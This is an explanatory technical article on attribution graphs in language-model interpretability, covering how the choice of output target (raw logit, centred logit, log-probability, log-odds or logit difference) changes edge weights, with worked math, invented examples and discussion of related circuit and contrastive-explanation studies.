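# Choosing the output nodes of an attribution graph

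## What an attribution graph is and where its output nodes come from

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next word on one prompt. The words of the prompt are at one end and the candidate next words are at the other. Between them are the internal concepts that were active while the model processed the prompt. Arrows connect these items, and each arrow has a number for how strongly one item raised or lowered another. Attribution graphs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the inner workings of neural networks in terms a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the version discussed here. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations, have since published replications and extensions of it.

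Whoever builds an attribution graph has to choose one or more output nodes. The tracing runs backwards from these nodes towards the prompt, usually starting from the score of the most likely next token. Starting from the score of a less likely token, or from the difference between two scores, would produce a different graph. How different depends on how the edge weights are calculated.

### From a prompt to a probability

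A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each position in the prompt has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads add information from earlier positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform what is already at a position and add the result.

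After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream at the final position, which gives a vector x, and compares x with a stored vector u_v for each token v. The table of these stored vectors is the unembedding. The comparison is a dot product, and its result is the token's logit:

z_v = u_v · x

Logits can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

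p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_w exp(z_w)

where w runs over the whole vocabulary. It follows that the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference of the two logits, p_a / p_b = exp(z_a − z_b). A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely. Another consequence is that a token can become less probable while its own logit stays put, because some other logit went up.

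Attribution graphs rely on linear relations throughout, so they end at logits, which are linear functions of x, rather than at probabilities, which are not. The analyst uses the probabilities only to decide which tokens get an output node and how much weight to give each one.

### Features in place of neurons

Ameisen and colleagues draw the graph with the units of a transcoder, a second network they train to imitate the model's MLPs. They could have used the model's own neurons, the individual units inside the MLPs, but the transcoder's units are easier to interpret. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them.

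A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a very large set of features. Each feature has an encoder vector, and the dot product of that vector with the residual stream is the feature's preactivation. If the preactivation exceeds a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. Each active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the predicted output. Training penalises both prediction errors and feature activity, so that only a few features are active on any given token.

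The type that Ameisen and colleagues prefer is the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. For layer ℓ the reconstruction is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D(k→ℓ) a(k)

where a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k and D(k→ℓ) is the matrix of decoder vectors with which those features write to layer ℓ. The simpler per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer. It works in attribution graphs too, but it tends to give longer chains, since many layers may hold a copy of what is really one step.

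The largest cross-layer transcoder for 18L, an 18-layer research model, had 10 million features, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million. Around a hundred features are active at each token position. People name the features by looking at the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote, so a label such as "say DAG" is an interpretation and may be wrong in detail.

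A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder substituted for all its MLPs. For 18L, the best replacement model produced the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that produces a different top token half the time is a poor guide to why the original produced the one it did.

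### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues fix this by building a separate stand-in for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns (the weights with which each position draws on earlier ones) and the denominators used in its normalisation steps. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder, keeping the recorded patterns and denominators. Finally, at every layer and position, they add an error term equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's. On that prompt, all the local replacement model's activations and logits match the original's exactly.

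The outputs match because the error terms correct any difference between them. The paper compares the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts from it further away. Equal outputs do not prove that the mechanisms are the same, which only interventions on the model can test.

The second purpose of freezing the attention patterns and the denominators, and the more important one for the arrows, is to make the direct effect of one feature on another linear. An attention head's output at some position is a weighted sum of vectors from earlier positions, each multiplied by a fixed matrix that belongs to the head (the OV matrix, for output and value). In the running model, the attention weights depend on the residual stream, so doubling a feature's activation may change both what the head carries and how strongly it attends, and there is no clean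 way to separate the two effects. If the weights are constants, the head is an ordinary matrix multiplication, so doubling its input doubles its output.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a normalisation step divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the first component gives (6, 4), which has length 7.2, so the normalised second component falls from 0.8 to about 0.55 even though its input is still 4. If the denominator is held at 5 instead, the second component stays at 0.8 and the first doubles to 1.2.

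The MLPs are still nonlinear, so the transcoder replaces them, mapping each MLP's input to its output. The only nonlinearities left in the local replacement model are the features' own thresholds, so a feature's activation affects a later feature's preactivation linearly. The drawback is that the graph can show what information moved from one position to another but not why the attention heads moved it.

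### Edges and nodes

Let s be the node where an arrow starts and t the node where it ends. Ameisen and colleagues define the edge weight as

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s on the prompt. The factor w(s→t) is the amount by which the preactivation of t rises for each unit of activation in s, counting only direct routes, those that pass through no other feature. The authors call w a virtual weight, since the number is stored nowhere in the model and has to be worked out:

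w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

Here d(s,ℓ) is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs over the layers ℓ from the layer of s to the last one before t. The matrix J(ℓ→t) adds up all the linear routes from the position of s at layer ℓ to the position of t at its own layer. Along each route, a step through the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, while a step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the frozen attention weight. A backward pass from t, with gradients stopped at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the denominators, gives the edges into t from all earlier nodes at once, without listing the routes one by one.

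Because the relations are linear, the edges into a feature add up to its preactivation:

h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

(The published formula has w inside this sum, but the surrounding sentence makes clear that it means the edge weights A.) Suppose a feature with activation 4 and virtual weight 0.5 has an edge of +2.0 to t, a second feature with activation 1.5 and virtual weight −0.4 has an edge of −0.6, and an error term has an edge of +0.1. The preactivation of t is the sum of these three edges, 1.5. If the threshold of t is 1, t is active with activation 1.5.

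The graphs contain four types of node:

- output nodes, which stand for candidate next tokens;
- feature nodes, one for each feature at each position where it is active, so that a feature active on two tokens appears twice;
- embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt;
- error nodes, for the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

Arrows start at features, embeddings and errors and end at features and outputs. Nothing leads into an error node, so a chain traced back to one stops there. The list of node types has grown a little since 2025. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that add a type of node for attention.

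An output node has no encoder vector, so the formula for w uses a direction in the final residual stream, taken from the unembedding, in place of e_t. The analyst sets this direction by choosing the target, which is the quantity the output node represents. For every other receiving node, the trained transcoder has already fixed e_t.

### The 95% rule

Most users never make that choice, because there is a default. *Circuit Tracing* gives an output node to each of the most likely tokens, in order, until they hold 95% of the probability or there are ten of them. According to a note in the paper, the authors chose the threshold arbitrarily, and fewer than three tokens reach it in the cases they study.

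The number of output nodes therefore depends on how confident the model is, and the remark about fewer than three tokens does not always hold outside those case studies. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the open-source library of that name. They asked Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It gave "Austin" a probability of 44.1%, "not" 7.7%, "the" 5.3%, "Texas" 4.1% and "Fort" 3.6%, for a total of 64.8%. The next five tokens can have at most 3.6% each, so the top ten cover at most about 83%, and the selection reaches the cap of ten tokens well before it reaches 95%. Under the default rule, a graph meant to explain "Austin" would also include "not" and "the" as output nodes.

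Readability seems a likelier reason for so low a cap than computing time, though the paper does not give a reason. A graph with dozens of output nodes would be harder to read. Each output node needs a backward pass, but so does each feature node whose inputs one wants to know. With about a hundred active features per position, even a ten-token prompt has around a thousand feature nodes, so ten more passes would add little computing time.

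The circuit-tracer library uses the same rule by default, starting the graph from either the ten most likely tokens or as many of the top tokens as it takes to reach 0.95 of the probability, whichever is fewer. Anthropic released the library as open source, from a project led by participants in its Fellows program and Decode Research, and it made attribution graphs practical for people outside the company. As Hanna and colleagues describe it, users can change the number of logits or supply a function of them, such as the difference between two logits, which earlier work on circuits had already used. Users who supply only a model and a prompt get a graph built with the default, so it is easy to overlook that a choice was made.

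The default appears to be the same in later versions. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a maximum of 10 logits and a probability threshold of 0.95. It also lists a demonstration notebook on custom targets, which can be specific logits or directions. This documentation belongs to a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, so it is weaker evidence than the main repository would be. In 2026 Neuronpedia announced an update to the library that concerns another kind of transcoder, and the short notice mentions no change to the outputs.

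### A graph with one output node

The main worked example of Ameisen and colleagues is an invented acronym. They gave 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model continued with "DAG". (The tokenizer marks capitals with a separate token, so strictly the output is "dag".) That token had a probability of 0.992, so a single output node passes the 95% mark. All other tokens share the remaining 0.8%, so by the softmax formula, the logit of "DAG" exceeds that of any other token by at least ln(0.992 / 0.008), or about 4.8.

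Three main paths lead to that one node, starting from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for saying its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" or "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. Those promote features like "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit. On shorter paths, attention heads carry a word's features straight to the output. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one also contribute. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the authors suspect that it actually contributes by steering attention, which the graph leaves out.

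For example, one feature in the middle of this graph is labeled "say DA_". In the paper's interactive display, its largest inputs are +0.098 from a feature for "digital", +0.083 from one for "Analytics" and +0.071 from an error node on the last token. A feature for saying a short acronym contributes −0.020. The "say DA_" feature in turn contributes +0.118 to a "say D_" feature near the end of the model and +0.042 directly to the output node for "dag".

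Suppose someone traced the same prompt back from a different token, such as "da". This wouldn't change the model's run, so the features would keep their activations. The edges between them would also keep their weights, because neither a_s nor w(s→t) refers to the output when t is a feature. The +0.098, +0.083 and +0.118 would therefore stay the same. The +0.042 would change, because it depends on the direction that the output node reads. It would probably go up, since "da" is second on the display's list of the tokens that the "say DA_" feature promotes most, and "dag" is tenth.

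The new final edges change the scores of nodes much further back, because a node's influence is an unsigned score summed over all its direct and indirect paths to the output nodes, and every path ends with a final edge. If the output is "da", the features for "Group" and for saying G would probably drop in the ranking, since "da" has no G in it. This is a guess from the feature labels, not a measured result.

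Which nodes a reader sees depends on their influence. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence, usually about a tenth of the total. On long prompts they may also build the graph outwards from the output nodes, following only the most influential features, without computing the edges into the others. Two graphs of the same prompt can therefore have the same weight on every edge they share and still show largely different features.

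## What a single output node measures

The simplest attribution graph has one output node for one token, as in the graph for "DAG". The analyst must choose which of at least four quantities to use as that token's score. This choice determines the vector the output node uses to read the final residual stream, and therefore the weights of the final edges.

### Four scores for one token

Call the explained token b, and let w run over the whole vocabulary, which has V tokens. With natural logarithms throughout, the four scores are:

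- the raw logit, z_b;
- the centred logit, z_b − z̄, where z̄ is the mean of all V logits;
- the log-probability, log p_b = z_b − log Σ_w exp(z_w);
- the log-odds against all other tokens, log(p_b / (1 − p_b)) = z_b − log Σ_{w≠b} exp(z_w).

All four measures start with the token's own logit and differ in what they subtract from it. The raw logit subtracts nothing, so it doesn't depend on other tokens. The centred logit subtracts the unweighted average of all the logits, so a token the model would never produce counts as much as the strongest alternative. Log-probability and log-odds subtract a quantity that depends mostly on the tokens with high logits.

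Log-probability and log-odds can each be calculated from the other, but their scales are very different. "DAG", with a probability of 0.992, has a log-probability of −0.008 and log-odds of 4.8. "Austin", which Gemma-2 2B gave a probability of 0.441, has a log-probability of −0.82 and log-odds of −0.24. Its log-odds are negative because the other tokens together are more likely than "Austin", even though no other single token is nearly as likely.

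### A shift that changes nothing

Suppose every logit rises by the same constant c. The softmax formula gives

exp(z_v + c) / Σ_w exp(z_w + c) = e^c exp(z_v) / (e^c Σ_w exp(z_w)) = p_v

so no probability changes. The raw logit has gone up by c all the same. The centred logit has not moved, because the mean rose by c too, and log-probability and log-odds depend only on the probabilities.

A feature that raised every logit by 1 would therefore have an edge of +1 to any raw-logit output node, although the model would make exactly the same prediction without it. A real feature is unlikely to do precisely this, but nearly every feature has some average effect over the vocabulary. If ū is the mean of all the unembedding vectors and d is what the feature adds to the final residual stream, its contribution to the logit of b splits into two parts:

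u_b · d = ū · d + (u_b − ū) · d

A raw edge includes the term ū · d, which centring removes. This term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax.

Another reason to distrust the raw number is that two models can assign the same probabilities to every possible text and still have different raw graphs. Adding a fixed vector k to every unembedding vector shifts all the logits on a prompt by k · x, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it shifts each raw edge by k · d. The centred direction u_b − ū stays the same because k cancels in the subtraction.

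Adding the same constant to every logit leaves a weighted sum of logits unchanged exactly when the weights add up to zero. The raw logit has a single weight of 1, so the shift changes it. The centred logit has a weight of 1 − 1/V on the explained token and −1/V on each of the others, so it stays the same. So does the difference between two logits, which *Attribution Patching*, a post on Neel Nanda's website, recommends partly because it equals the difference in log-probability.

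### Telling a raw graph from a centred one

The edge formula that Ameisen and colleagues give has the same form whether the output node's input vector is u_b or u_b − ū. Hanna and colleagues describe the output nodes of circuit-tracer as logits and do not mention a mean. Their package documentation lists no setting for centring.

Anyone with the unpruned graph and the model's logits can check whether an output node measures a raw or a centred logit by adding up the edges into it. These edges sum to the node's value, so the total from all features, embeddings and error nodes should be z_b if the logit is raw and z_b − z̄ if it is centred. The sum has to allow for any fixed biases in the model, which belong to no feature and can be large. *Attribution Patching* reports that in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, a bias in the final normalisation step raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative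 to "Mary", out of a total difference of about 3.

The size of the shared part determines whether the difference matters on a particular prompt. If ū · d is close to zero for all the important features, the two graphs will be nearly the same. Otherwise, features that raise logits across the vocabulary rank too high in the raw graph, and features that lower them rank too low.

### The gradients

Raw and centred logits are linear functions of the final vector x, so their directions, u_b and u_b − ū, are the same on every prompt. Log-probability and log-odds are nonlinear functions of x. To use them in a graph of linear effects, the analyst has to approximate them linearly around the x that the model produced, using their gradients at that point.

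The only curved term in the log-probability is the logarithm of the sum. Its gradient is

∇ log Σ_w exp(u_w · x) = Σ_w p_w u_w

which is the average of the unembedding vectors, each weighted by its token's probability. Hence

∇ log p_b = u_b − Σ_w p_w u_w

The explained token appears twice here, once on its own and once inside the average. Collecting the two gives

∇ log p_b = (1 − p_b) u_b − Σ_{w≠b} p_w u_w

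Now let q_w = p_w / (1 − p_b). This is the share that token w holds of the probability left over after b, so the q_w of all the competitors add up to 1. Taking out the common factor,

∇ log p_b = (1 − p_b) (u_b − Σ_{w≠b} q_w u_w)

For the log-odds, the sum inside the logarithm already excludes b, and the same steps lead to

∇ log-odds = u_b − Σ_{w≠b} q_w u_w

The gradient of a token's log-odds is the token's unembedding vector minus the average of its competitors' unembedding vectors, weighted by their shares of the remaining probability. The gradient of the token's log-probability points in the same direction, but its length is multiplied by 1 − p_b, where p_b is the token's probability.

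The centred logit corresponds to the special case in which all the competitors are equally likely. Each q_w is then 1/(V − 1), and the log-odds direction equals u_b − ū multiplied by V/(V − 1), a factor that is practically 1 for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Centring therefore treats all other tokens as equally likely, which is seldom true of a language model's predictions.

Log-odds and centred-logit targets differ in how they treat features with scattered side effects. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that looks like "say 15" but also promotes unrelated words such as "gag", "duty" and "temper". They believe that these effects hardly matter, because the feature is active in places where none of those words is a plausible continuation. The log-odds target gives such effects almost no weight. If "duty" holds a millionth of the remaining probability, raising its logit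 by 3 reduces the feature's credit for the explained token by only 0.000003. Centring also gives a single stray word very little weight, but it can give a feature too much credit for affecting many implausible tokens at once. A feature that lowered the logits of a fifth of the vocabulary by 2 would get a centred credit of 0.4, even if the model would never have produced any of those tokens.

Using log-odds takes little extra work, since circuit-tracer accepts a direction as a custom target. The analyst runs the prompt, drops b from the list of probabilities, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The analyst then uses these probabilities as weights to average the other tokens' unembedding vectors, and subtracts the result from u_b. The weights stay fixed while the graph is built, much as the attention patterns do.

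### An invented example

Hanna and colleagues use the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in their sample code. The example below uses the same prompt with invented features and numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only three tokens, and four features together produce their logits.

| Feature | basketball | football | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, "say a sport" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
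| J, "Michael Jordan" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| K, "not football" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| G, "any word" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logit | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

The remaining probability is about 0.024, of which football has 73.1% and "the" has 26.9%. A feature's log-odds credit is therefore its contribution to basketball, minus 0.731 times its contribution to football, minus 0.269 times its contribution to "the". For S this is 3 − 0.731 × 3, or 0.81. For K it is 0 − 0.731 × (−2), or 1.46.

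| Feature | Raw logit | Centred, 3 tokens | Centred, 100,000 tokens | Log-odds | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 0.020 |
| J | 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.049 |
| K | 0 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.46 | 0.036 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw logit gives G a credit of 1, although G doesn't affect the prediction, and gives K no credit, although K lowers the main rival's logit. It also ranks S first. S raises the logit for "basketball" a lot, but it raises the logit for "football" by the same amount, so its only net effect is to put both ahead of "the".

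Centring also gives K a credit of 0.67, but only because the vocabulary has just three tokens, so football makes up a third of the average. The next column adds 99,997 tokens. G raises each of them by 1, S, J and K leave them unchanged, and another contribution, not in the table, keeps them all improbable. Football is now one token in 100,000, so K's credit falls to 0.00002, while G still gets exactly zero. In a vocabulary of realistic size, centring therefore removes the effect common to all tokens but still misses the suppression of a particular rival.

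The log-odds credits add up to 4.27, but the actual log-odds are 3.69. The credits are calculated from the tangent to the log-odds curve, so they add up to z_b − Σ q_w z_w. The gap of 0.58 is the entropy of the competitors' shares, which measures how evenly they divide the remaining probability. It would be zero if there were only one competitor. J's credit of 2 is exact for a change of any size, because J affects only basketball's logit and the log-odds are linear in that logit. K's credit is exact only for very small changes. Turning K down by a tenth lowers the log-odds by 0.150, while the tangent predicts 0.146, and the error grows if K is removed completely.

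### Confidence and log-probability

The ranking in the last column of the table is the same as for log-odds, but the numbers are about forty times smaller because of the factor 1 − p_b. This factor is 0.56 for "Austin" at a probability of 0.441, 0.1 at a probability of 0.9, and 0.008 for "DAG" at 0.992, so every edge into a log-probability node shrinks towards zero as the model approaches certainty.

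A log-probability cannot go above zero. In the invented example it is −0.025, so no feature could raise it by more than 0.025. Log-odds have no upper limit. A feature that adds 1 to basketball's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged adds 1 to its log-odds, whether the probability was 0.5 or 0.999.

In a graph with only one output node, the shrinking is harmless because all the final edges shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. The pruning algorithm that Ameisen and colleagues describe removes the factor, because it takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and divides them by their total. Log-probability and log-odds therefore lead to the same pruned graph, apart from rounding.

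The same division turns the raw and log-odds credits in the table into shares of direct influence:

| Feature | Raw logit | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | 19% |
| J | 33% | 47% |
| K | 0% | 34% |
| G | 17% | 0% |

If K affects the output only directly, pruning the raw graph removes K and any earlier features that matter only because they activate K. The pruned graph then gives no sign that anything suppressed football. Normalisation can't fix this, because it only rescales the edges of the target the analyst chose.

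The factor can mislead someone who compares unnormalised edges between prompts. A feature whose only effect is to add 2 to the explained token's logit has a log-probability edge of 1 where the token's probability is 0.5 and an edge of 0.016 where it is 0.992. The edges differ only because the model was more confident on the second prompt. Similarly, an average of such edges over a set of prompts mostly reflects the prompts on which the model was unsure. Log-odds edges avoid this problem, but they still depend on context, though less strongly, because the credit for raising or lowering a competitor changes with the competitors' shares, which vary from prompt to prompt.

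When the model is confident in a token, an edge to its log-probability also understates the effect of removing a large contribution to the token's logit. The slope of the log-probability with respect to that logit is 1 − p_b, which increases as the probability falls.

### What a final edge leaves out

An edge into an output node measures only a direct effect on the node's score, whichever score the analyst chooses. Treating direct effects as overall importance can mislead, most clearly in direct logit attribution, an older method that multiplies what a component writes to the residual stream by a token's unembedding vector. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak examined a four-layer transformer and found attention heads that consistently remove what earlier heads have written. Direct logit attribution still credits the earlier heads as though their output had survived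 to the end.

Attribution graphs are partly protected from this problem. Their edges include paths through later attention heads, with attention patterns frozen, so if a later head cancels part of what a feature wrote, the feature's final edge already reflects that. If an MLP does the cancelling, the graph shows it separately, as another feature or an error node with an edge of the opposite sign. The original feature keeps its large positive edge, and the reader has to notice the negative edge that offsets it. Changing the target from a raw logit to log-odds makes no difference, since the cancelled output doesn't affect any token.

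Ameisen and colleagues tested how well final edges track importance. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature by setting its activation to zero and measured how far the model's output moved, using KL divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions. They correlated the size of this effect with three predictors, all on logarithmic scales. A feature's influence over all paths predicted the effect best, followed by its direct edge to the logit, and then its activation alone.

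So direct edges do contain useful information about importance, though less than influence does. The test can't show which of the four scores is best, because it didn't compare them. It also measures something slightly different, KL divergence, which depends only on probabilities. A feature like G would not change the KL divergence, but a feature that moved probability from football to "the" would, even if basketball's probability stayed the same.

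### When one logit is the right target

A single logit is suitable for finding what raised a token at all. Someone who wants to know how the model came to consider a sport needs to see S near the top of the graph, but log-odds would place it third because it also raised football. In a real example, the graph for the acronym prompt includes features for being inside an acronym, which raise "DAG" and presumably other strings of letters. A log-odds target would discount those features to the extent that such strings hold the remaining 0.8% of the probability. An explanation without them would be incomplete, because the choice of letters matters only once the model is continuing an acronym.

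The centred logit is better than the raw logit for this purpose because it removes the credit for G and leaves the credit for S and J almost unchanged. The only extra step is subtracting a mean vector that is the same for every prompt.

A single logit misleads when the question is why the model chose one token over the alternatives. K is the obvious example, but features like S may be a more common problem, because many features support a whole class of answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for instance, Ameisen and colleagues find some features that promote numbers ending in 5 and others that promote numbers of roughly the right size. Both kinds raise the logit of "95", and a single-logit graph counts the full increase. Under log-odds, a feature's attribution also depends on how much it raises the alternatives. If most of the remaining probability is on numbers such as 94 and 96,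 a feature for numbers around 95 loses much of its attribution, because it raises those too, while a feature for a final 5 keeps nearly all of it. The reverse is true if the main alternatives are 85 and 75.

Log-odds still treat all the competitors as one group, and the mix of tokens in it may not suit the question. In the "Austin" example, "Texas" has only about 7% of the probability not assigned to "Austin", and tokens outside the top five have 63%. A feature that raised "Austin" and "Texas" equally would keep about 93% of its credit, so the graph would do little to explain why the model named the capital instead of the state. Explaining that requires a target that compares "Austin" with "Texas" alone.

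## Explaining why one token beat another

A question such as why Gemma-2 2B preferred "Austin" to "Texas" is about the gap between two scores, and the gap can itself serve as the target. For an explained token b and a competing token c, the logit difference is

z_b − z_c = (u_b − u_c) · x

The difference between the logits of tokens b and c is, like a single logit, a linear function of the final vector x, so an output node can represent it exactly. The only change to the graph's construction is that the output node uses the direction u_b − u_c instead of u_b.

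If a feature adds a vector d to the final residual stream, its contribution to the logit difference is

(u_b − u_c) · d = u_b · d − u_c · d

A feature's attribution to the difference between two logits is its attribution to the first logit minus its attribution to the second. Anyone who already has the edges to both logits can subtract one set from the other without running another backward pass. This works for edges, which have signs, but not for influence, which adds up absolute values. A feature that adds 3 to both logits has a strong direct influence on each of them but none on the difference.

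The target, z_b − z_c, equals log(p_b / p_c), so it measures how much more likely b is than c. "Austin" is about 10.8 times as likely as "Texas", so their logit difference is about 2.4. Raw and centred logits give the same difference because the mean cancels in the subtraction.

The log-odds direction turns out to be an average of these pairwise directions:

u_b − Σ_{w≠b} q_w u_w = Σ_{w≠b} q_w (u_b − u_w)

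The weights q_w are again the competitors' shares of the remaining probability, so "Texas" gets only about 7% of the weight in the average for "Austin". In the logit difference between "Austin" and "Texas", it gets all the weight.

### One feature, two competitors

In the invented Michael Jordan example, "basketball" has two competitors, "football" and "the". Subtracting each competitor's contributions from basketball's gives two different accounts of the same prediction:

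| Feature | basketball − football | basketball − "the" |
|---|---|---|
| S, "say a sport" | 0 | 3 |
| J, "Michael Jordan" | 2 | 2 |
| K, "not football" | 2 | 0 |
| G, "any word" | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

S gets no credit against "football" because it raises both sports' logits by the same amount, and J and K tie for first. S comes first against "the", and K gets no credit. J gets 2 both times because it affects only basketball's logit, and G gets nothing against any competitor. The totals equal the logit gaps, 6 − 2 and 6 − 1, without the leftover that log-odds credits have.

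Both columns describe the model's run equally accurately. One shows why the model produced "basketball" rather than another sport, and the other shows why it produced a sport at all. A report that K was a main cause of "basketball" is therefore incomplete unless it names the competing token.

### From philosophy to saliency maps

Philosophers call an answer to "why P rather than Q?" a contrastive explanation. Suppose Anna had a meeting at nine and took the train to work on a day when bus drivers were on strike. The strike explains why she took the train rather than the bus. The meeting doesn't, because it was just as good a reason to take the bus. But the meeting does explain why she took the train rather than staying at home, and the strike is irrelevant to that question. The meeting corresponds to S and the strike to K.

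In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) applied the idea to language models, citing a 1990 article by the philosopher Peter Lipton. They observed that choosing a next token also means choosing its part of speech, number, tense and meaning, among other things. An explanation of the token's score alone mixes the evidence for all of these. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually attributes this choice mostly to the last word, "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". The important word was "dog" when they asked why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when they replaced "crying" with "walking".

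Their explanations are saliency maps, which score the prompt's tokens rather than internal features. They adapted three existing methods. Gradient × input multiplies each input embedding by the gradient of the output score, and erasure measures how much the output score changes when one input token is zeroed out. For both, the contrastive score is the score for the explained token minus the score for its competitor. Gradient norm sums the absolute values of the gradient, so the subtraction has to happen before the norm is taken, because subtracting one norm from another gives a different result.

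To judge the results, Yin and Neubig used prompts where they knew the right evidence in advance. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the word that makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong. They wrote rules to pick out such words in 12 sets of sentence pairs, then measured how well each saliency map agreed with the words picked out. They did this for a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion. The contrastive versions agreed better overall on all three measures, while the ordinary versions did not always beat random scores. For most methods, the contrastive version's advantage grew as the evidence got further from the predicted word.

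They also ran a user study with ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student saw a prompt, two possible next tokens and an explanation of the model's choice, and had to guess which token GPT-2 had given the higher probability. The results cover 4,000 guesses, on prompts balanced so that the model was right half the time.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when the model was wrong | Rated useful |
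|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that contrast improved accuracy significantly for both methods, but only by about 1.5 percentage points. The students found contrastive erasure far more useful than ordinary erasure, but it barely made them more accurate. When the model was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, they still did little better than chance. The task also suited contrastive explanations, because it asked the students to choose between two tokens.

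### Mary rather than John

Circuits researchers adopted the logit difference in the same year to measure a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious competitor is "John", the subject. Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, or odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

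Its average probability, however, was only 49%. On many prompts, tokens other than the two names must have held much of the rest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, counts only 79.7% of its answers as correct. The gap could come from a stricter scoring rule, such as requiring "Mary" to beat every other token, or from differences between the two sets of prompts. A large logit difference shows that a token beat the named competitor, but the token may still have lost to another one.

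To find the attention heads behind the preference, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct effect on the logits with its effect from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell, the head had contributed to the preference. Three heads in the last few layers stood out, and they named these Name Mover Heads. These heads attend most to the indirect object and copy its name to the output.

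Replacing the output of two other heads made the logit difference larger instead. Like Name Mover Heads, these heads attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, and so of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. A target consisting of Mary's logit alone would also show these heads, with negative edges. The logit difference removes whatever makes the model predict a name at all. The replacement sentences serve the same purpose, since they keep the sentence structure and change only the names.

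The circuit also contains S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), which make "John" less likely by reducing the Name Mover Heads' attention to the repeated name. An attribution graph of the same prompt would not show this step, even with a logit difference as the target, because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed.

### Singular against plural

In Wang and colleagues' circuit, separate heads raise the answer and suppress its competitor, but a single unit can do both. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, found examples in GPT-2's MLPs while studying grammatical agreement. In "William described this ___", one neuron in a late layer raises the logits of singular nouns such as "movie" and lowers those of plural nouns such as "movies". Another neuron favours plural nouns after "these" and "those", and a third favours singular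 verbs after singular subjects. A target made of the logit of "movie" alone would miss the first neuron's effect on "movies".

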